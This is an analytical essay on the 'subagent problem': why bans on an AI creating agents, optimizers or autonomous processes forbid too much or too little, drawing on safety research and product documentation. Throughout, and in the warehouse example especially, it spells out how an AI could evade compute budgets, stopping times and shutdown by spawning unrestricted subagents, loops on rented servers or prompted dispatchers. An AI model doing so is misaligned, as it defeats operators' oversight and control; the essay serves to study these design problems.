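# Why rules against creating new agents forbid too much or too little

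## Why forbid an AI to create other agents?

A ban on creating agents forbids an AI system to set up other agents. Designers can write the ban into the system's goal or instructions, and legislators can write it into law. Provisionally, an agent is a system that chooses its actions for the outcomes they bring about. A chess program that picks moves in order to win fits this definition, and a pocket calculator does not. Whether anyone can make the definition exact is an open question, and much of the trouble with the ban comes from that uncertainty.

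Few people would want a rule against creating other agents for its own sake. The rule supports other restrictions that designers put on AI systems, such as a compute budget (a cap on processor time), a stopping time or a duty to accept shutdown. Each of these restrictions applies to one particular system. If the restricted AI can set up a second system that works for the same goal, the restriction still holds for the first but no longer achieves anything. AI safety researchers call this the subagent problem. A subagent is an agent that the restricted AI sets up or directs to work for its goal while it keeps running. A successor is an agent that takes over the goal or the role, and a changed version of the restricted AI counts as one.

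### How a second agent undoes a limit on the first

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected the standard examples in a short post, *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). In one, an AI has the goal "achieve X using only this many computer cycles". It could reach this goal by building a subagent that pursues X with no limit on cycles, as long as building the subagent stays within the AI's own limit.

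Tightening the limit does not help in most cases. Suppose the limit is B cycles, the work on X takes W cycles, and setting up a subagent takes K cycles. If W is greater than B, the AI cannot do the work itself. If K is less than B, it can still get the work done, because the limit counts the K cycles but not the W cycles that the subagent then spends. Until B drops below K, lowering it only increases the number of tasks that the AI needs a subagent to complete. For software, K can be just the cycles needed to run a single command. As Armstrong notes, the same is true of limits on energy and other resources.

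The off switch fails in a similar way. Armstrong thinks that installing the button is trivial and that designers can even motivate an AI to let people press it. But the button stops only that AI. Its subagents keep running, and a motive to shut itself down does not by itself give the AI a reason to shut them down too. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) analyzes a more elaborate switch, a safety interlock that halts an AI once a measure of its power passes a set maximum. The measure covers the AI and its subagents together, so if the projected total passes the maximum while the first subagent is still under construction, the interlock halts the AI in time. In the riskier case, the total passes the maximum only after the subagent has started, and the interlock stops the main AI but not the subagent. The subagent probably has no interlock of its own, because the main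 AI built it to score better on its reward function and an interlock would not have improved the score.

The third example concerns AI systems that stop at "good enough". A maximiser picks whatever action gives the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that scores outcomes and "expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes by their probability. A satisficer is content with any action whose expected utility reaches some threshold. With one point per paperclip and a threshold of 9, it can rest once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips. That looks safer than a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Armstrong had already argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that the safety is thin, because for any utility function U

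E(U, if an agent maximising U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisficing U exists).

Unlike a satisficer, a maximiser always makes the best available decision. So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold, it can also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser that carries out the strategy, and this may well be simpler.

BruceyB, a commenter on the 2011 post, described a case in which a satisficer cannot reach its target by playing as a satisficer. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips. In a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and, if she turns that down, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one. She could also send a maximiser to play in her place. Other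 commenters pointed out that a satisficer that cannot edit its own code might do this, and that its "minions" may go on working after the satisficer itself is satisfied.

Some participants in that discussion objected that a satisficer whose current plan already clears the threshold has no need to change. Another objection was that if the ceiling is inside the utility function, so that ten paperclips are worth no more than nine, Sally expects 8.5 either way and gains nothing from the switch. Armstrong answered that this second kind of agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and both sides agreed that their remaining disagreement was mostly about terminology. The argument still supports a limited claim, already troubling for a designer, that a "good enough" rule does not exclude building a maximiser and sometimes requires it. Armstrong concluded that satisficers may be as dangerous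 as maximisers unless "exceedingly well programmed criteria" ban every variant of this move, which amounts to asking for a rule against creating new agents.

The last example is the Oracle, an AI that only answers questions, in a "box" that gives it no other channel to the world. Armstrong wrote that it can stay in the box while planning an unboxed copy of itself, which it could bring about through the content of its answers. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he imagined an AI with the job of finding the best plan for some goal within its controllers' means. The AI is itself an unusually effective part of those means, so for almost any goal the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan might not say so explicitly. It might have someone copy the AI's software into an agent as one step among many, or arrange for people to consult the AI often and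 always follow its advice.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop will stop, just as a map service asked for directions to one town does not send the traveller on to another. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the suggesting but not the plan itself. That seems right, but the argument assumes a planner strong enough to treat itself as a resource, and Armstrong called it "somewhat weaker" than the related argument about satisficers.

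### Why almost any goal gives a reason

None of these examples depends on the AI's particular goal. Armstrong pointed out that an AI with nearly any goal benefits from creating subagents that share it. A second agent with the same goal can pursue it where the first cannot reach and after the first has stopped running. The second agent adds more when the first is more tightly restricted. This makes creating subagents a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that serves many different ends. Even an AI whose only goal is on-time parcel delivery has this reason to create them, without any hostility towards its operators or wish to survive.

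The word "nearly" covers several exceptions. The AI must be able to make something that shares its goal, and a commenter on the 2015 post observed that humans find this very hard to do with AI. Another replied that people would be much better at it if they could copy and modify their own brains, as a program perhaps can. The gain from the subagent must also exceed the resources used to set it up. And the goal might include a broader limit, say "X, with no more than B cycles spent by anyone on my behalf". Then a subagent gains nothing, but somebody has to define what counts as "on my behalf", which is the original difficulty again.

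Holtman added a counterweight in an earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). An advanced AI in an unpredictable environment does not know exactly which sub-goals it will pursue later, so it does better with subagents that it can stop and redirect, even if the controls use extra resources. This makes a swarm that nobody can stop less likely. It does not restore the operators' restriction, though, because the controls belong to the AI, and once the operators switch the AI off there may be no one left to use them. (Holtman's own criteria for a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction and shutdown without resisting, accordingly include a demand that the subagents it constructs obey shutdown commands.)

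A rule that binds one AI system may not apply to its successor. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers guarantees that the United States might give about what its AI systems will refuse to help with, and how a guarantee about one system could cover the next, which the first may help develop.

### What a ban would give up

A milder rule of this kind already exists. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" for tasks that a model carries out on its own. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, and the suggested record also has fields for the latest time and the maximum cost. The model may not spawn sub-agents unless its instructions explicitly authorise it, and the same restriction applies to other high-risk activities such as hacking, deception and self-modification. This is the October 2025 wording, and OpenAI's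 *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce a further revision in August 2026 but mention no change on this point.

The permission matters because agents that create agents are now ordinary products. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that subagents in Claude Code, its programming assistant, could now spawn subagents of their own, in chains of at most five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". Anthropic's documentation for the product gives a default of three levels and a cap of 20 subagents running at once, with no limit on the total over a session. These subagents do routine, useful work, such as searching a body of code or running its tests and returning a summary. Some use cheaper models, and subagents' requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation. An unconditional ban would end all of this work, including the large part that doesn't get around any restriction.

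### A warehouse and ten cases

A single hypothetical case makes it easier to compare different wordings of the clause. An AI schedules deliveries for a warehouse, and its goal is to get orders to customers on time and cheaply. It may use 1,000 processor-hours a day, it must stop at 18:00, and its operators have told it not to create other agents. During the day it might set up any of the following.

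1. A script that renames a folder of delivery files once and then ends.
2. A standing job that reorders stock whenever the count falls below a threshold.
3. A route solver, which takes a list of addresses and trucks, searches for the cheapest set of routes and returns it.
4. A trained demand forecaster, which predicts tomorrow's orders from past ones.
5. A truck-dispatch policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) and then frozen, so that it learns nothing further.
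6. A request to another firm's AI service, for instance to rebook missed delivery slots.
7. A second running instance of itself.
8. A note that a later run of the AI will read and follow.
9. A company, or a standing contract with a haulier.
10. A human contractor with written instructions.

All ten are delegation to some degree, because something or someone else carries out part of the AI's task. The clause is meant to stop only some delegation, and the list alone is not enough to tell which.

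At 14:00 the AI writes a route solver and runs it for 40 processor-hours, which count against its budget of 1,000. The solver returns the routes and exits. The people who set the budget and the stopping time have no reason to object. Now suppose that at 17:50 the AI puts the same solver into a loop on rented servers. Every fifteen minutes until morning, the loop takes in new orders, computes new routes and sends them to the drivers' phones. The AI stops at 18:00 with 400 hours of its budget unspent, but the scheduling continues all night on processor time that nobody counts.

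The second instance, by contrast, is clearly another agent. But if the AI starts it at 13:00 to handle the southern district, the two together use 900 processor-hours, and both stop at 18:00, they stay within all the operators' limits. If the AI instead starts the same instance under a different account, with no budget or stopping time, neither limit holds.

So a bypass occurs when something else pursues the restricted AI's goal outside the restriction, which in the warehouse means after 18:00 or on processor time beyond the 1,000 hours. A clause is too broad (over-inclusive, in legal terms) if it forbids cases that are not bypasses, and too narrow (under-inclusive) if it permits cases that are. One clause can be both. On an ordinary reading, "create no other agents" forbids the second instance even when it stays within the processor budget and stops by 18:00. It permits the solver even when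 it runs all night, since few people would call a route solver an agent. This happens because the clause depends on what kind of thing is created, while a bypass depends on how that thing runs.

Trucks will drive tomorrow morning on a schedule that the AI finished at 17:00, but this is not a bypass, because producing tomorrow's schedule is the AI's whole job. A lasting effect is a bypass only if something goes on doing the AI's work. The standing job in case 2 is a borderline case. It buys stock at 03:00, which serves the goal, but it follows a fixed rule that the AI wrote in the afternoon. Whether it is a bypass depends on why the operators chose 18:00 as the stopping time. The job is harmless if they wanted to free the computers for other work, but it is a bypass if they chose 18:00 because no one is on hand at night to catch a bad purchase. The stopping rule has the same wording in both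 situations. Armstrong complained that a subagent is almost impossible to define, and his doubtful cases included corporations and employees. The standing job adds a second difficulty, because even a designer who could define a subagent perfectly would still have to know what the restriction was for.

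## What does "build no optimizers" forbid and permit?

A ban on building optimizers forbids quite different things depending on which of the word's two established meanings the designer intends. A designer who cannot define "agent" may choose the more technical word "optimizer" because computer scientists already use it for programs that look for the best solution to a problem, and the subagents that cause trouble are the ones that push towards a goal.

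### Searching for the best option

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by what happens inside the system. On this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. A planning program qualifies because it compares plans. So does the algorithm that trains a neural network, because it searches through possible settings of the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The finished network usually does not qualify. Training optimizes an image classifier to make few mistakes, but the classifier generally does no optimizing when it labels a picture.

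Training could also produce a network that runs a search itself, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking one. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. They mostly considered networks produced by a simple training algorithm, not subagents that an intelligent agent decides to build, though they noted that some of their points apply to subagents too.

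This definition does not depend on results, because definitions that do can count the wrong things as optimizers. Daniel Filan (2018), in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, considered definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or acted randomly. A bottle cap would then count as an optimizer of water staying in the bottle, since the water would evaporate or spill without it, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose. Filan did not find this example very compelling, because a defender can add that an optimizer must have no simpler description than as an optimizer, and a cap has one. He also gave the example of his liver, which that added condition does not exclude. It is a complicated organ, he could earn no money without it, and it could hardly do anything else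 that would leave him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that it optimizes his bank balance.

This kind of definition would make the clause far too broad for the warehouse. If drivers cannot find misnamed files, many more orders arrive on time with the renaming script than with no script or a random one. The script and the label printer would both count as optimizers of punctual delivery.

Filan wanted a definition of "optimizer" that people could check by reading a program's code, without running it. A clause against building optimizers needs the same kind of definition, because the AI has to know whether something is forbidden before building it. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed one. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition exists. They worry about a system that pushes towards a coherent but unsafe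 objective, and they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Steering towards a target

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, also focused on outcomes but used a stricter test. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

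Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It minimises (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1, by repeatedly subtracting 0.001 times the slope, 4x(x² − 2). At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the first step moves x to 1.004, and later steps bring it to 1.41421. If someone changes x to 3 mid-run, the next steps bring it back down, whereas most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. According to Flint, every basin has an edge, and in this example a negative x makes the program settle on −√2 instead.

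A team building a house is an optimizing system too, because it will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. The bottle cap also fails the test, because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a drop that gets out does not return. In the liver example, Flint says that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and that the question of which part does the optimizing need not have an answer.

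Flint's definition is hard to use in a clause that forbids the AI to create a thing, because it applies to whole physical systems and the AI's contribution to one of them may be tiny. Suppose the warehouse already has purchasing software, and the AI types in the rule "below 20 boxes, order 50". That one line of text turns the software, the shelves and the supplier into an optimizing system. Being an optimizing system is also a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, and a robot that carries the ball over barriers is a stronger one. A designer could compare systems by how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb, but would still have to choose a cut-off.

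### The first five cases

| What the AI sets up | Does it search? | Does it steer towards a target? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One-off renaming script | No | Barely |
| 2. Stock-reordering job | No | Yes |
| 3. Route solver | Yes | Only within its own memory, unless something keeps acting on its answers |
| 4. Demand forecaster | Probably not, but training it is a search | No |
| 5. Frozen dispatch policy | Hard to tell | Yes |

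The route solver is an optimizer in the plain sense that it searches possible routes for the cheapest one. One truck with ten stops can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders. A ban on search therefore forbids even the harmless run at 14:00. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) gives the similar example of a program that solves linear programs, which means finding the best values under a set of linear constraints. The program runs an optimization algorithm, but there is no reason to expect its output to push the outside world in any particular direction.

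A rule based on Flint's definition might forbid the solver too, because a computer running such an algorithm counts as an optimizing system whose target is a state of its own memory. Skalse answered this kind of objection by comparing a machine that solves large linear programs very quickly with one that also tries to prevent people from switching it off. A commenter replied that every computer program runs on a physical machine, and only engineering keeps its effects within the intended task. Skalse agreed that the effects can go beyond the task and thought people should examine this case by case.

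A designer could use the distinction to ban only systems that steer something outside the computer. This works better for the solver, because it permits the single run at 14:00 and forbids the overnight loop, which keeps steering the trucks. But it also forbids running the same loop between 14:00 and 17:45 on processor time that counts towards the budget, even though that is not a bypass.

The stock-reordering job steers the way a thermostat does. If somebody takes away a pallet, the job replaces it, but it never compares options. A ban on search therefore permits it, even when the operators wanted no purchases at night. Abram Demski (2019) objected to the search definition on these grounds in *Selection vs Control*. Thermostats, plants and probably guided missiles steer towards targets without search, and some of them are powerful.

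Demski also gave a reason for a ban on search. The best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as chess programs do, so the ban might still stop the most capable subagents. But Demski thought that systems become agent-like somewhat before they are that powerful, and a subagent doesn't need to be very capable to buy stock at 03:00.

The frozen dispatch policy is a more serious gap. In its simplest form, it is a table that lists which truck to send where in each situation. Skalse pointed out that a simple tabular agent trained by reinforcement learning comes to push its environment steadily in one direction, although it runs no optimization algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model can never be a mesa-optimizer. The search took place during training, and afterwards the policy only looks up the answers. *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised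 Optimisation*, a summary of another researcher's taxonomy, calls this amortised optimization and places it on a spectrum, with direct optimization, which works out the best answer on the spot, at the other end. A ban on search would permit the dispatch policy, even though it could send out trucks for years after the AI that trained it had stopped.

If the policy is a neural network instead of a table, training may or may not put a search inside it. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of when this happens. Training has a total optimization power P, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Finding a network that performs x bits of search whenever it runs uses up f(x) bits of P, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

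(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 20x. With 10 kinds of situation the total is 100 − x, which is highest when the network does no search at all. With 100 kinds it is 10 + 0.8x, which rises with x up to the limit of 50, where nothing is left of P. On these invented numbers, a depot with ten kinds of day gets a policy made of habits, and a depot with a hundred gets one that searches. The same clause would permit the first and forbid the second, although both dispatch trucks towards the same goal and may run equally far past 18:00.

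The forecaster is the opposite case. It takes in past orders and returns a number, much like the image classifier, and Flint gives a similar network, one that identifies faces, as an example of something that is not an optimizing system. But training the forecaster is a search through parameters, so an AI that follows the ban literally may use a forecaster but may not make one. If the forecaster's output sets the threshold in the reordering job, the two together steer the stock level, although neither searches once training is over.

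Even the renaming script partly fits Flint's definition of an optimizing system. It turns many possible sets of file names into a single correct one. It also corrects a file that somebody misnames before the script reaches it, but not one misnamed afterwards. It is therefore a very weak optimizing system, and a sensible cut-off would exclude it.

### Looking for search inside a network

To enforce a ban on search, someone has to tell whether a system searches. This is easy for the route solver, because the search is written in its code. It is harder for a trained network, which is a large collection of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what those numbers compute, has made some progress on this question since 2024.

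The evidence is strongest for networks that play games. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested Leela Chess Zero on puzzles that are hard to judge without considering later moves. They altered the network's internal activity at particular squares and measured how its choice of move changed. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) summarises the result: the squares where future moves would land had unusually large effects, so the network was using information about those moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to positions up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers several lines of play, although the behaviour varied strongly with the position. According to the subtitle of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, learned priors override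 look-ahead. If so, a network can contain a search and still not act on it.

The closest parallel to the dispatch policy is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned by reinforcement and had no built-in model of its environment. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict for each square whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. These predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and they improved when the researchers made the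 agent wait five steps before moving.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent used these plans. They built levels with a short and a long solution and added the probes' directions to the agent's activity to make it take the long one. In the agent's third layer, this worked in 98.8% of trials when they redirected the agent's own path and in 80.6% when they redirected a box. Directions from untrained probes worked in 27.8% and 4.1%, though the 27.8% figure varied widely between runs. This is good evidence of something like search in one small network. But the definition by Hubinger and colleagues also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the probes decode only moves and pushes. The researchers also had to guess in advance which facts about a square the agent might represent, and a truck-dispatch network would need new guesses. They left open whether a generic agent can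 learn to plan in a generic environment.

Researchers studying planning in language models have mostly looked at whether a model chooses a later word before it writes the words leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known example. Given a line ending in "grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku held "rabbit" and "habit" as candidate rhymes before it wrote the next line. When researchers suppressed its internal features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line.

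Later studies with open models have had more mixed results. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both caused the model to produce that word and shaped the words before it. One test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model needs "an" because the next word is "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the two smallest models always wrote "a". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, performance on the "an" cases fell. With rhyming couplets, the same models showed little planning of the words before the rhyme. The researchers could push the larger models towards a different rhyme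 about 40% of the time, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers replaced that activity with activity from a run with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B (the 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts). It had almost no effect in the other models, which kept going back to the rhyming word in the first line. Yet *What's the plan?* (2026), which steered models with a simpler technique, reports some planning even in the smallest models it covers and calls implicit planning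 pervasive. The papers disagree partly about what counts as planning, and a ban on search would run into the same disagreement.

Choosing a rhyme early is also very different from scoring many options against an objective, so evidence that a model does this in couplets would not make it an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. A negative result shows only that the model lacks one mechanism on one task, and Hanna and Ameisen found that the mechanisms differ from task to task. The July 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and explaining planning or deception in the largest current systems.

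So the clause needs a default for networks that nobody understands. If it permits every network in which nobody has found a search, the AI can train almost any dispatch policy. If it permits only networks that have been shown to contain no search, it forbids nearly all of them, including the forecaster.

### "Train no models"

With the stricter default, the designer might as well ban training. The rule "train no models" is much easier to check, because training takes data and processor time and usually leaves a log. It forbids the forecaster and the dispatch policy without anyone having to look inside them.

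The rule also forbids fitting a line. Say the warehouse had 100, 110 and 120 orders on the last three Mondays. The AI fits the line 90 + 10t, where t is the number of the week, and predicts 130 orders next Monday. It found 90 and 10 by minimising the squared errors over all possible lines. This is a search through parameters in the same sense that Hubinger and colleagues use for learning algorithms. Any spreadsheet can do it. The designer could exempt models with fewer than, say, 1,000 parameters, but that would also exempt a dispatch table with 500 entries, which could keep sending out trucks all night.

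A bigger problem is that the AI can get a capable subagent without training anything. It can write a page of instructions telling an existing language model to act as night dispatcher, reading new orders every fifteen minutes and assigning trucks until the morning shift arrives. Programming assistants such as Claude Code already start their subagents this way. No parameters change, so on a strict reading of "build no optimizers" the AI has built nothing. The clause would therefore stop the AI from spending several hours training a night dispatcher but let it set one up in a minute at 17:59.

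## What does "launch no autonomous processes" forbid and permit?

A ban on launching autonomous processes combines "process", which has an exact meaning in an operating system, with "autonomous", which has no exact meaning. An administrator can precisely enforce a ban on starting processes, but that ban stops most ordinary software work and can miss the night dispatcher that the AI sets up at 17:59. The word "autonomous" is meant to separate the harmless processes from the troublesome ones, but most people who have tried to define it treat it as a matter of degree.

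### Counting processes

A process is a running copy of a program, with its own memory and identification number. On Linux, the operating system most servers use, a new process starts when an existing one asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to create it. An administrator can cap the number of processes that a user account may run, and the kernel then rejects any request above the cap. Enforcing the cap doesn't require anyone to judge what a program is for or check whether it contains a search.

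The cap blocks a lot of harmless work, including the renaming script. Suppose the folder holds 500 files. A shell script (a list of commands that a person would type) that calls the system's renaming program once per file starts 501 processes, one for itself and one for each file. A Python script can rename all 500 files in a single process. If the AI's own program has a renaming function, it starts no new process. All three methods leave the folder the same, but a ban on new processes permits only the last.

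The restriction hinders programming more, because a build tool usually starts the compiler separately for each source file, and a test run may start dozens of processes. An administrator could instead list the programs that the AI may start, but then somebody has to decide which programs are harmless, and the kernel's count of processes does not help with that.

The ban also misses a good deal. Most servers run a scheduler, a program that launches other jobs at set times. To set up the stock-reordering job, the AI only edits a file, adding a line to the scheduler's table, and the scheduler starts the job at 03:00. A request to another firm's AI service starts no process on the warehouse's computers either, since the work happens on the other firm's machines. The note for a later run is only a file, and the operators would have started that run anyway.

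The ban can also miss what the software industry calls subagents. In the multi-agent feature that OpenAI sells to programmers, a "root" model can create subagents, send them messages and wait for their results. OpenAI's servers carry out these steps, and OpenAI tells customers not to execute them in their own applications. When the warehouse AI creates a subagent this way, the warehouse's kernel therefore receives no request to start a process, so it can't block one. A subagent in Anthropic's Claude Code is mainly a new conversation with a model, so it needs no new process on the user's machine either, although a subagent that runs commands will start some.

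| What the AI sets up | Does the AI start a process on the warehouse's computers? | How long does it work without the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Renaming script | Yes, one or hundreds | Seconds |
| 2. Stock-reordering job | No, the scheduler does | Months, in runs of about a second |
| 3. Route solver | Yes, unless it is part of the AI's own program | Minutes, or all night in a loop |
| 4. Demand forecaster | Usually, to train it | Hours of training, then an instant per forecast |
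| 5. Frozen dispatch policy | Usually, to train it | As long as the trucks follow it |
| 6. Request to another firm's AI | No | The warehouse may not know |
| 7. Second instance | Yes on its own machines, no on a provider's | Until its task or the day ends |
| 8. Note for a later run | No | The note does nothing until a run reads it |
| 9. Company or haulier | No | Years |
| 10. Human contractor | No | Weeks |

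The first column classifies work by where it runs and who starts it, but neither determines whether something is a bypass. Running the solver at 14:00 and running it in a loop at 17:50 both start a process, so the rule has to distinguish them by the word "autonomous".

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

In 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, defined how "agentic" a system is as the degree to which it "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They split this into four components:

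- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects.
- Environmental complexity concerns the range of settings in which the system succeeds. A program that plays every board game expertly scores higher than one that plays only chess.
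- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff score higher than an automated system that follows fixed rules.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably reach its goal with little human intervention. A car that drives itself in some conditions has more of it than an ordinary car.

Shavit and colleagues wrote that no clear line separates "agents" from systems like GPT-4, and they treated agenticness as a matter of degree.

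A process can score high on one of the four components and low on the others, which makes it hard for a designer to turn them into a yes-or-no rule. The stock-reordering job has as much independent execution as anything in the warehouse, since it can buy boxes for months without help, but it has almost none of the other three. The route solver works on a problem that is hard for people, but at 14:00 it returns an answer and exits. A clause that forbids whatever scores high on any one component forbids both, including the solver's harmless run, while a clause that forbids only what scores high on all four permits both, including the solver's loop that runs until morning. The designer could weight the components and add up the scores, but the white paper has no scale for doing this, and a restriction on processor time gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

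Lawmakers have also treated autonomy as a matter of degree. The European Union's AI Act describes an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy, but gives no scale for them. It does set a numerical threshold for training computation. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

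Osogami, a researcher at IBM, considers training computation the wrong quantity for regulating agents, because much of their ability comes from computation they do while working. Measuring that computation would not be much better. Researchers know less about how ability grows with it, several parties can run the same agent in parallel, and an agent that keeps learning blurs the line between training and use. It is also hard to say what counts as one run when one run stores results for the next. Osogami proposes regulating agents by how long they act on their own, measured in actions.

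The argument starts with single actions, which are harmless in normal conditions because developers can recognise and exclude harmful ones. A few actions in a row are not very different. But nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions are safe when a system chooses them together to reach a goal, so regulators should prohibit sequences of that length. In the simplest version, if experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk, then sequences of up to T actions have low risk, and an agent may take T consecutive actions on its own. If nothing goes wrong, the limit can grow.

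This helps someone drafting a clause, because the agent can observe its own actions, whereas the state of the world is hard to define and impossible to observe in full. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, where a limit in the thousands may make sense. A clause for a warehouse needs a limit that separates ten much smaller things.

### Choosing a cut-off

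A fixed limit on running time is a poor test of whether a process is autonomous. The second instance that handles the southern district from 13:00 to 18:00 runs harmlessly for five hours, while the loop that starts at 17:50 becomes a bypass after ten minutes. Any limit short enough to stop the loop at 18:00 also forbids the second instance, and any limit long enough to permit the second instance lets the loop run until at least 22:50. A rule that names the hour at which everything must end would work better, but it would not need the word "autonomous".

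It is also unclear what to time. The stock-reordering job takes about a second per run and repeats for months. In Claude Code, a background subagent can leave a command running after its own turn ends, so the subagent and the command can have different durations.

A fixed time limit would also go out of date quickly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum post summarising a study by the company, reports that the time Claude Code works before stopping in its longest sessions rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. A 30-minute limit would not have affected even those sessions at the start of the three months, but would have interrupted them by the end. The rise was smooth across the releases of new models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the models could already work more autonomously than people let them. If so, the limit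 partly measures users' habits.

Counting steps fails in the warehouse for a similar reason. The script that renames 500 files takes 500 steps. The night loop runs 48 times between 18:00 and 06:00, and if each round consists of reading the orders, computing routes and sending them out, it takes 144 steps. Any limit that lets the renaming finish therefore lets the loop finish too. If each message to one of the 12 drivers counts as a separate step, sending alone takes 576 steps, and a limit of 550 correctly allows the renaming and stops the loop, though only the way of counting has changed. A step limit would also allow a standing contract with a haulier, which takes one signature and lasts for years.

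Osogami has a partial answer to the renaming example. In the more general version of the proposal, a sequence has low risk if it is similar enough to one that experience has shown to be safe, and renaming 500 files is much like renaming 50. But somebody then has to judge which sequences are similar, so the count alone is no longer enough to decide. A clause would also have to specify whether the count starts again when a later run of the AI picks up the note from case 8 and continues.

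Under the last candidate definition, a process is autonomous if nobody approves what it does. If one approval at the start is enough, a supervisor who clicks "yes" to a route update at 17:50, without noticing that it repeats, has made the whole night's scheduling non-autonomous. If every action needs approval, the route solver at 14:00 is autonomous, because nobody approves each route it compares. A human contractor counts as non-autonomous either way, because a person carries out every action, yet a contractor who works toward the AI's goal through the night is one of the clearer bypasses on the list.

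Approval also depends on the user's settings. According to the same forum post, experienced Claude Code users let it act without asking for approval more often than new users do. If a user chooses a mode that approves actions automatically, subagents run in that mode too. The same subagent doing the same work could therefore be autonomous for one user and not for another.

### Published rules and product limits

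AI companies already restrict when their models may start subagents, without defining autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires explicit authorisation, and the documentation for the companies' programming assistants shows more clearly what counts as authorisation in practice. The wording of that documentation changed several times during 2026.

In June, OpenAI's documentation page *Subagents* stated that Codex, the company's programming assistant, "only spawns a new agent when you explicitly ask it to do so." By default, at most six agent threads could be open at once, and a subagent could not start subagents of its own. In batch jobs with one subagent per row of a table, each subagent had 30 minutes unless the user set another limit. OpenAI gave practical reasons, warning that deeper nesting could turn a broad instruction into "repeated fan-out", with higher costs, longer waits and less predictable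 behaviour.

Later that month, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) described a new version that made the old rule one of several modes. In "explicit-request-only" mode, the user must ask for subagents in each turn, with a phrase such as "use a subagent" or "delegate this", and instructions stored with the project don't count as a request. In "proactive" mode, Codex may start subagents whenever it judges that delegation would help. The caps on threads and depth still apply, and every subagent works inside the same sandbox, which limits what the session may touch.

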